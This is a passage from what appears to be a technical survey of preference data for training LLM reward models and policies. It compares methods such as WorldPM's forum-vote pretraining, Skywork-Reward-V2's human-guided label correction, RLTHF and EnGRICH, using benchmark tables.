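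To make UltraMix, the researchers kept pairs if the prompt was well written and the chosen answer scored fairly high and above the rejected one. This first version had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO. They then added 17,000 pairs on maths and code and 3,000 that mostly asked for information or reasoning. The final version gave the best average for all eight starting models.

For Llama, the filtered 170,000 pairs beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points, and the 20,000 added pairs raised the score by another 1.9. For Qwen, the corresponding gains were 0.9 and 1.6 points. Removing doubtful labels therefore seems to have mattered less than getting the right mix of tasks, although the added maths and code pairs had to pass the same label check.

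*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated these influences more systematically by using DPO on a newer Tülu model with eight billion parameters and changing one part of the data at a time. A better scoring method raised the average by 1.8 points, better prompt selection by 1.1, and better pairing of the scored answers by 2.5. The most useful pairs had high scores and a moderate gap of two or three points on a scale from 0 to 9.

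The scoring experiments come close to changing only the labels, because the prompts and the pool of answers stayed the same. Labels from a prompted judge, Llama 3.1 70B, produced a policy that scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on labels from a leading reward model, even though the reward model led on RewardBench by 94.3 to 84.0. The judge's instructions made a somewhat larger difference. The policy averaged 43.5 when the judge scored each answer separately and 40.3 when it compared two answers under detailed guidelines. The starting model scored 34.0, so even the worst set of instructions produced most of the gain.

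The gain is again concentrated on benchmarks graded by a model. With the best instructions, the policy's score rose from 13.8 to 33.8 on Arena-Hard, which a model grades, but only from 24.3 to 26.4 on LiveBench, whose questions have objective answers. He and colleagues used only labels from models, so these figures measure differences between model judges and don't show how labels from people or votes would compare.

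In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained reward models and policies on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is based on forum votes, and on three synthetic datasets, including UltraFeedback. They wanted to find out which pairs to keep within each dataset. Using a model that had already gone through preference training, they calculated the score gap that DPO implies for each pair and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Training on these pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. They reasoned that a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin teaches it little.

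This rule conflicts with the one behind UltraMix. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed gap, lowest first, so the first pairs they keep are those in which the model prefers the rejected answer. Djuhera and colleagues remove pairs in which their reward model does the same. Both report better policies, and each rule could be right for different pairs. When a model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, or it may record a preference that the model hasn't learned yet, and the score gap can't distinguish the two cases.

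## Training reward models on millions of forum votes

Forum votes did little to improve the policies in the previous section, but those experiments used at most 500,000 pairs, and most trained the policy directly on human-written posts. A reward model only has to rank text, so votes may suit it better, and forums hold many millions of them. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 million pairs. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, wanted a general model of human preferences that developers could fine-tune on smaller datasets.

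### Choosing a forum

The team first trained the language model Qwen2.5 7B separately on 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer on five benchmarks. ArmoRM is an existing open reward model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels in the RMB benchmark. RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety.

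| Training data | Arena votes | Tests with known answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Stack Exchange, maths site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 | 72.4 |

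The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored far higher than those trained on the other two forums and close to ArmoRM, even though none of the Stack Exchange posts are chatbot answers. Training on only the mathematics posts, or only Stack Overflow, worked almost as well as training on the whole network. This suggests that most of what the model learned from these votes was not specific to a subject. It may have learned something like whether an answer addresses the question and is coherent.

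The Reddit result doesn't show that Reddit data is unsuitable in general, because the team sampled two replies at random from each post and required only that their net votes differed. SHP and LitBench used selected subreddits and the timing rule, which made a large difference in LitBench's tests.

On Stack Exchange, the team counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. The gap between two answers' scores hardly mattered. Training on pairs that differed by one or two votes gave an average of 70.3 on the same five benchmarks, and training on pairs that differed by 11 or more gave 70.7. SHP's creators found that larger gaps helped, but they were predicting votes on the forum they had trained on.

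The team also tried to clean the data by removing every pair in which Qwen's 72-billion-parameter reward model scored the rejected answer higher. This raised Quora's average from 62.8 to 72.2, but Stack Exchange's only from 71.7 to 72.5. A model trained on the removed pairs chose the wrong answer almost as often as the other models chose the right one. After training on the pairs with the strongest disagreement, it picked the better answer on RewardBench only 16% of the time.

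Wang and colleagues concluded that filtering mainly trains the new model to reproduce the old model's rankings, and that apparent contradictions between votes may reflect real preferences. They kept the unfiltered votes, but the experiment can't show whether the voters or the old model was right. Training on pairs chosen because the votes contradict a good reward model's rankings will teach the opposite rankings, whether the voters made a mistake or wanted something else.

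### Three patterns as the data grows

For the main runs, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets during training to see whether it followed a power law, in which the loss after $N$ pairs is proportional to $N^{-b}$. Under such a law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage, which would be about 7% if $b$ were 0.1.

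| What the tests measure | Test sets | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers | 3 | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Picking the correct answer | 6 | No improvement | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Improves on all |
| Agreeing with subjective labels | 3 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The flawed answers in the first group either contain inserted factual errors or are well written but incomplete or off topic. A policy can easily exploit reward models that miss such flaws, so steady improvement here is useful. The improvement also suggests that reward models miss these flaws partly because they have too little training data.

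The second group covers code, maths, science and general knowledge, and instructions that a program can check. In this group, more votes reliably helped only large models. A small model may lack the knowledge needed to capture why voters preferred the correct answer, and so learn some other difference between the two answers.

The three subjective sets come from very different sources: arena votes, the trained annotators behind HelpSteer2, and GPT-4. None showed a benefit from more forum votes, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B model.

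On safety, the models got better at judging answers to harmful requests and then levelled off, but late in training they got worse on harmless requests that look dangerous. The team suggests the models had become more cautious.

In the 72B run, the training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as the gradients spiked. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This explanation is speculative because it rests on one training curve.

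### Style and the missing improvement

The researchers attribute the third pattern mainly to style. Stack Exchange voters somewhat favour longer answers, and early in training the reward model relied on length more than the voters did. It relied on length less with more data and larger model sizes. On a test set whose labels favour longer answers, its score would then improve little, or even fall, while the model was improving in other ways.

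To see how this happened, the team split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer won and 57% of pairs where the shorter one did. A model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so this one had already learned something besides length. After that, accuracy on the first group stayed roughly level while accuracy on the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so most of the later training went into learning why a shorter answer sometimes wins.

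A best-of-N test supports this account. The researchers generated 256 answers to each prompt and used WorldPM to select one at successive points in its training. The selected answers became shorter as training progressed. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B model's selections kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge picks the best output from a human perspective, they peaked at 600,000 pairs.

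The team then applied a version of style control to the subjective test sets, fitting weights for length and formatting alongside the reward model's score. This made a growing difference on arena votes and GPT-4's labels, consistent with the explanation, and the 72B model now beat the 7B model on arena votes. But more training data still brought no improvement. Results on HelpSteer2 were also flat, and style control barely changed them, so style can't explain the plateau there.

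Overconfidence could also cause the plateau, because the loss penalizes it. If 70% of voters prefer answer A, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61. A model that gives A a 95% chance has a loss of about 0.93, even though it picks the answer most voters prefer. However, the plateau remained in the style analysis, which also rescales the scores to fit the labels and should therefore remove most of this effect.

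Some labels are wrong. One arena prompt asked whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The voter chose a false proof that it must. WorldPM gave the higher score to the other answer, which had a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. Errors like this limit how well any model can predict votes, but WorldPM had not reached that limit. The 7B model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8% of arena votes, while the same base model predicted 65.5% when trained instead on RLHFlow, a public collection of about 800,000 preference pairs.

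Qwen's Hugging Face page for *WorldPM-72B* offers a broader explanation. A subjective label averages many qualities, and WorldPM may get better at judging some of them while agreeing less with the labels on others. This is plausible but hard to test, because the team measured only length and formatting.

More votes can help reward models learn subjective preferences. Stack Exchange votes are partly subjective, and accuracy on held-out votes from that network kept rising with data and model size. Training on LitBench's 44,000 pairs made an 8B model much better at predicting votes on stories from the same forum. The plateau appears when the votes come from one group and the test labels from another, most likely because people who vote on technical answers want partly different things from people who use chatbots, so 15 million votes from the first group are weak evidence of what the second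 group prefers.

### What the votes add before fine-tuning

The WorldPM paper recommends fine-tuning the model before use. To measure the benefit of the forum stage, it compares Qwen2.5 models trained with and without that stage, after fine-tuning them on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, about 100,000 from UltraFeedback, or the 800,000 in RLHFlow. It describes all three datasets as human preference data, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels.

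The table shows how much the forum stage changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the tests in each group. All scores include style control.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Subjective labels | Correct answers | Flawed answers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7B | +1.4 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +2.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72B | +1.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 7B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
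| UltraFeedback | 72B | +0.8 | +3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| RLHFlow | 7B | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| RLHFlow | 72B | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The forum stage helped most when there was little other data and when the test had a correct answer. With HelpSteer2, the 72B model's accuracy at picking the working program on one coding test rose from 70.5% to 78.8%. With RLHFlow, most of the 72B model's gains were about a point or less, and its accuracy on one maths test fell from 87.8% to 86.2%. Differences this small may be noise.

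The losses on flawed answers look larger when WorldPM is compared with itself before fine-tuning. It was then right about 90% of the time on two of these three tests. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, the 72B model was right only 79.5% of the time on one of them, slightly less often than the model not trained on the votes. Fine-tuning can evidently undo some of what the model learned from the votes, so a developer would need to test for flawed answers again afterwards.

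When the fine-tuned reward models chose the best of 64 answers on Arena-Hard, the forum stage raised scores by 2 to 4 points at 7B and by about 1 point or less at 72B. It usually helped on AlpacaEval too, but with RLHFlow it lowered the 7B model's score from 53.2 to 51.0.

These comparisons don't control for the amount of preference training. The model with the forum stage saw 15 million more pairs than the model without it, so the gain could come from more preference training of any kind. Replacing the votes with 15 million pairs labelled by a judge model would show how much the votes contribute.

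The team also used WorldPM in Alibaba's own training. They fine-tuned two 72B reward models on in-house preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train the 32B model QwQ with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The paper reports in-house gains of 4% to 8%, but this range fits only three of the five tests: code (56.6 to 64.5), instruction following (61.2 to 66.2) and creative writing (73.5 to 78.1). Maths rose by 2.3 points and open questions by 1.1. A model graded the answers on these in-house tests, following Arena-Hard's method. On the public benchmarks, Arena-Hard rose by 2 points, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench hardly changed.

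For maths and code, developers can increasingly reward a policy by checking its answers with a program, and for factual questions they can search for evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more forum votes helped least where no such check exists, which is where reward models matter most. They expect progress there to come more from better labels and better ways of modelling preferences than from more pretraining data.

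### What changed since 2021

Askell and colleagues introduced the idea of training on votes before fine-tuning, which they called preference model pretraining. They found that the benefit shrank with more fine-tuning data. WorldPM extends this pattern to 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, where a small benefit remains.

The WorldPM paper says the earlier work left scaling unexplored, which is only partly right. Askell and colleagues plotted loss on held-out votes for models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and loss generally fell as the models grew. The largest model was off the trend, and they suggested it might have had too little data. They did not study how results change with the amount of forum data. They tested their models only after fine-tuning and on the same kind of data, whereas the WorldPM paper tests its models on unrelated benchmarks, with and without fine-tuning.

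The 2021 researchers found that pretraining on the preference loss alone transferred poorly and, with enough fine-tuning data, was worse than no pretraining. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut based on trivial features such as length, so they added the ordinary language-modelling loss to make it also imitate the preferred text. The WorldPM team ran into the same shortcut, but they use only the preference loss and rely on scale to weaken it.

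Askell and colleagues also used an artificial example to show that pretraining on an unsuitable ranking can do harm. They invented a ranking of 676 symbols, scrambled it by swapping symbols at random between 10 and 640 times, and pretrained a model on each scrambled version before teaching it the original order. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples the model needed to learn the original. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it would have learned faster with no pretraining. Pretraining only on whether a symbol belonged in the top or bottom half was about as useful as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking. This is why they turned votes into separate judgements of "good" and "bad", which still improved accuracy by about 2% with 5,000 fine-tuning pairs.

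WorldPM says it follows this choice, but the training it describes uses ordinary pairs, the format that worked less well in 2021. It doesn't compare the two formats, so it is unclear whether the difference still matters with 15 million pairs.

### Later tests and alternatives

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the 15-million-pair runs. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best outside test in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They used several reward models to train four policies with PPO and averaged the results on 20 benchmarks.

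| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| Skywork 27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM 72B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR 7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

WorldPM outperformed the four other existing reward models in the comparison, the strongest of which was Skywork 27B. WorldPM was also by far the largest of the five, so its advantage may not be due entirely to the votes.

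POLAR, the researchers' own reward model, did better still with a tenth of the parameters and a pretraining stage that uses no preferences. In that stage, it is given two answers from one language model and a third from another, and learns to score the two from the same model as more alike. It uses human rankings only in fine-tuning. POLAR also scores each answer against a good reference answer, which the other reward models don't get during policy training, but this explains less of its lead than the pretraining does. With InternLM3 as the policy, an ordinary 7B reward model trained on the same human rankings gave 59.7, adding reference answers gave 60.8, and adding the pretraining gave 63.2. A large first stage of training therefore seems valuable for reward models, but it doesn't have to use votes.

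Other developers have also moved away from raw votes. *Themis* (2026), a set of reward models for code, has a preference pretraining stage, but it uses about 110,000 pairs from existing preference and search datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million pairs, more than WorldPM used, but they attribute their results to careful selection as well as scale. The released WorldPM model has had few direct users. In June 2026 its page showed 18 downloads over the previous month, though that count would exclude any use inside Alibaba.

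Votes from a single community are still useful for narrower purposes, such as ranking stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit labels. They then used its labels on other human-written stories to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges ranked new stories from a policy throughout its DPO training.

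Among small judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But accuracy on the human-written stories was a poor predictor of policy quality. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, yet the policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. When the judge and policy had four billion parameters each, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

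The 32-billion-parameter judge supplied all these ratings, so they reflect a model's predictions of Reddit votes rather than readers' own judgments. It also answers without reasoning, which may favour policies trained by judges of the same kind. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

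## Methods that combine judge labels with human signals

Pretraining on forum votes and then fine-tuning mixes two sources of labels, as does NVIDIA's use of a reward model trained on human ratings to label synthetic pairs. Both methods use the sources in separate stages. Other methods combine them more closely by having people correct a judge's labels as the work goes on, or write text that the judge uses when it scores an answer.

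### Skywork-Reward-V2

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs that other developers had published in more than 40 datasets. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The pairs came with labels, so the main task was to find and fix the incorrect labels.

People and judge models first worked together on fewer than a million pairs, in eight rounds:

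1. A language model describes each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge this particular case.
2. Annotators check some of the pairs using these descriptions, a search engine and other language models, but have to make the final decision themselves.
3. A reward model trains on the judges' labels and is tested on the human ones. For each pair it gets wrong, a program fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetches fewer for pairs the model gets right: four if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, and one at 95%.
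4. Several judges label the fetched pairs. Their prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled.

The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without human involvement. Where the best reward model from the eight rounds disagreed with a pair's existing label, the judges chose the label, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. This left 26 million pairs. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. When two older reward models were used instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

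Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. But an eight-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eight rounds, with and without human guidance.

| Treatment of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
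| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 83.0 |

Reversing a discarded label helps only if the label was wrong. The reversed pairs added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, which suggests that the unguided judges often discarded good labels. The gap may be larger than the table shows, because the unguided version used reward models from the guided rounds.

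In the first round, filtering by unaided judges raised the average by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points.

Most of the benefit of human checking, though, came from annotators who used models as tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4, a smaller change than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs used in this test. The score reached 72.1 when they also had the model-written descriptions, and 74.2 when they had search engines and language models as well.

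Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and counted how often the original label came back.

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the method in the last row because the verified labels came from much the same procedure. The gap between the first two rows is more informative, with people beating judges by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. Yet the annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This made the work faster and the labels cleaner, but it put most of the human effort into pairs where people had a smaller advantage over judges.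 The researchers acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences.

The human labelling effort was small. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would cost at most about $80,000, though the researchers' own labelling was unpaid.

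The gains carried over to policies trained with the reward model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training with the new eight-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 after training with the company's older 27-billion-parameter one and 33.2 before reinforcement learning. Models grade the responses on all four benchmarks.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

If a judge labels most pairs correctly, a developer can save money by asking people only about the rest, but must first find the mislabeled ones. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for them with a reward model. GPT-4o labels every pair, the reward model trains on those labels, and the program then subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each of the same pairs. A large positive gap means that the label fits a pattern the reward model learned from across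 the data. A gap near zero means that the learned patterns don't clearly support the label, and a large negative gap means that they contradict it.

Suppose the cut-off for a large gap is 2. Pairs above +2 keep GPT-4o's label, and the program automatically reverses the label of pairs below −2. People label pairs starting at −2 and working upwards. The next reward model trains on these human labels and on the pairs whose labels look reliable. Its training data excludes many of the doubtful pairs in between. The human labels are each repeated several times so that the far more numerous GPT-4o labels don't outweigh them. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

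The researchers tested this on Anthropic's human-labelled pairs and on Reddit summaries, taking the "human" answers from the existing labels.

| | Anthropic | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs sent to people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy's wins against SFT, GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
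| Policy's wins, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy's wins, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Policy's wins, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On Anthropic's data, the targeted labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much as the same number of randomly chosen ones, which implies that the random labels added only about one point. But accuracy here was far higher than that of Pace and colleagues' preference models on Anthropic's data, so the test pairs were probably cleaner or easier.

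Choosing the right pairs for humans to label wasn't enough by itself. In a further test on Anthropic's data, accuracy started at 75.0% and was 75.7% after five rounds with no human labels. Adding targeted human labels without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs gave 75.8%, while doing both gave 87.7%. A few thousand corrections evidently make little difference if the reward model still trains on all the remaining errors.

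The policy trained on targeted labels even beat the one trained on all the human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the full human data, which their method partly filters out. That is plausible, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the policies, and a model judge may also favor the outputs of a policy trained on cleaner, more uniform labels.

Developers can also find hard pairs by checking where several judges disagree. In a small test on grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports that judge labels matched a human consensus in 77.4% of cases when three judges agreed and 57.9% when they split. A single judge's stated confidence can also help identify hard pairs. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge deciding which of two stories was more like a third agreed with people 92.8% of the time when its confidence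 was highest, and at about chance level when its confidence was low. The paper warns that keeping only confident labels biases a dataset towards easy cases. Having people label the low-confidence cases avoids this, as long as people can decide them.

Another method uses a few human labels to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, then has the classifier label the remaining pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares this with using about 100 times as many original labels from Anthropic's data. In a small human evaluation, the classifier's labels did better than the original labels with IPO, a variant of DPO, but worse with DPO itself, which is more sensitive to labelling errors.

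People can only correct a judge if they form their own opinion. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites research in which annotators who saw a model's label tended to defer to it, felt more confident and worked no faster. The same risk applies to ByteDance Seed's annotators, who start from a reward model's ranking, and to Skywork's, who consulted language models. To reduce it, *Double Triangle Annotation* proposes showing people two conflicting model answers instead of one suggestion.

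### A post without votes as a reference answer

Most text published online has no votes, or none that a developer can compare. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use such text. Its example is a post by someone who has tried several ways of cooking steak and prefers a cast-iron pan to a grill or an oven.

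A language model reads the post and writes a question that the post could answer, such as whether to use a grill, a pan or an oven. The same model then drops the question if the post doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The policy writes several answers without seeing the post, and a judge, Prometheus 7B, scores each one using the post as a reference. The highest-scoring answer, perhaps one that recommends the pan, becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring, perhaps one that recommends the grill, becomes the rejected one.

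A model still ranks the answers, and the person who wrote the post never compared them. The post adds knowledge and opinion that the judge may lack. The method also avoids the main weakness of forum pairs, because the policy wrote both answers.

The researchers applied this to 60,000 texts from Dolma, a public collection that includes web pages and Stack Exchange posts. They compared the result with the usual method, which used UltraFeedback prompts and the same judge without a reference. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral 7B Instruct after DPO.

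| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no reference | 26.6% |
| Questions from posts, no reference | 31.1% |
| Questions from posts, matching post as reference | 35.9% |
| Questions from posts, random post as reference | 16.7% |

About half of the 9.3-point gain over UltraFeedback came from the questions and half from the reference. An irrelevant reference eliminated the whole benefit of training. Post quality mattered surprisingly little. With 25,600 pairs, win rates stayed between 30.6% and 32.2% whether the researchers used good posts, mediocre ones or an unfiltered mixture. The judge had a large effect, and an older Skywork reward model that had not learned to use reference answers produced a win rate of only 16.1%, even with the right post.

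The method gained much less with a weaker starting model, where it beat UltraFeedback 17.6% to 15.6%. It did not improve maths or coding. On questions about books, a policy trained on Goodreads reviews won 26% of comparisons against one trained on the general collection, lost 19% and tied the rest. Training on a community's text therefore seems to help with that community's subject.

Tan and colleagues describe the posts as a source of human preferences, but GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons, so their main results show only that another model judged the answers better. One person's post is also a weak basis for a preference. A reader who likes grilled steak would give the pair the opposite label, and the procedure doesn't check the first person's opinion against anyone else's.

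### Human critiques that teach a judge what to notice

Unlike a label, a written critique records why an answer won. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such critiques to train judges that explain their verdicts. Developers usually reward these judges for picking the right answer, but with only two options a judge can be right for a bad reason, which training then reinforces.

The training data had 12,000 pairs with critiques by human annotators, from the dataset HelpSteer3, and 48,000 pairs with labels only. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turned each human critique into a list of key points. One helper model learned to write such a list for any new pair. Another learned to compare the list with the judge's critique and mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the critique's score is

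$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that covers three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. If it had missed both of those points, it would score 0.75. A judgement with the wrong verdict gets 0, and one with the right verdict gets 1 plus a bonus proportional to $q$, so a good critique can't make up for a wrong verdict.

If every verdict the judge gives on a pair is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the judge can't learn from them. In that case, it gets one chance to revise, with the key points and their marks but not the correct answer. Meanwhile, the first helper keeps training on the pairs without critiques. It gets a higher reward when its key points give higher scores to critiques that led to the right verdict. Developers need neither helper after training.

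The table compares the result with training on verdicts alone. LitBench and WQ-Arena test judgements of writing, and the average covers all seven benchmarks.

| Judge | LitBench | WQ-Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 62.8 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Trained on verdicts | 63.3 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Trained with critiques | 65.7 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 67.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
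| Trained on verdicts | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Trained with critiques | 69.6 | 65.2 | 70.3 |

On writing, training on verdicts hardly helped and sometimes hurt, while training on critiques added two to five points. The improvement depended on extending what the model learned from human critiques to pairs that had none. When Li and colleagues scored Gemma's critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with a human critique, Gemma averaged 67.4, no better than when it was trained on verdicts.

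Judges improved as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. However, each additional critique also brought more output from Qwen3.7-Max, so some of the gain may come from that model. A small Qwen policy trained with the Gemma judge improved from 15.2 to 21.4 on Arena-Hard 2.0, compared with 19.2 when trained with the judge that was trained on verdicts.

Fein and colleagues' smaller reward model, trained on votes from Reddit, agrees with that forum's voters on LitBench 78% of the time, more often than the best of these judges. Annotators' reasons improve how well a judge evaluates writing in general, but they don't replace votes for predicting what a particular community likes.

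### Where the human contribution enters

| Method | What people contribute | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Corrections, and examples that guide the judges | Trained annotators and the researchers |
| RLTHF | Labels for the pairs the judge finds hard | Hired annotators, through existing datasets |
| Posts as references | Knowledge and opinions | People writing online for their own purposes |
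| EnGRICH | Reasons for a choice | Annotators; Reddit voters for some label-only pairs |

These methods make little use of data from real communities, and none of the studies used votes to correct a judge. The method based on posts uses the posts' text but not their votes, and EnGRICH includes LitBench's votes as one of several sources of plain labels.

Results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest one reason. A reward model trained only on a public set of 100,000 arena votes correctly predicted 69.4% of other arena votes, more than a model trained on any other public dataset the team tried. But its average score over seven benchmarks was 61.7, compared with 68.8 for the model trained on UltraFeedback. The model trained on the 26 million checked pairs correctly predicted 77.3% of arena votes, though those pairs may include some arena votes.

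Votes could still show where a judge goes wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates that judges agree with arena voters about 62% of the time. Its method needs about 870 human labels to narrow that estimate to a range of ten percentage points. That is few enough for a developer to run the check before deciding what to ask people for. If the judge makes scattered mistakes, targeted labels are the cheapest remedy. If it lacks facts, as with the steak, a reference text helps more than another label. If it picks the right answers for the wrong reasons, its labels will look fine, and only comparing its reasons with people's will reveal the problem.
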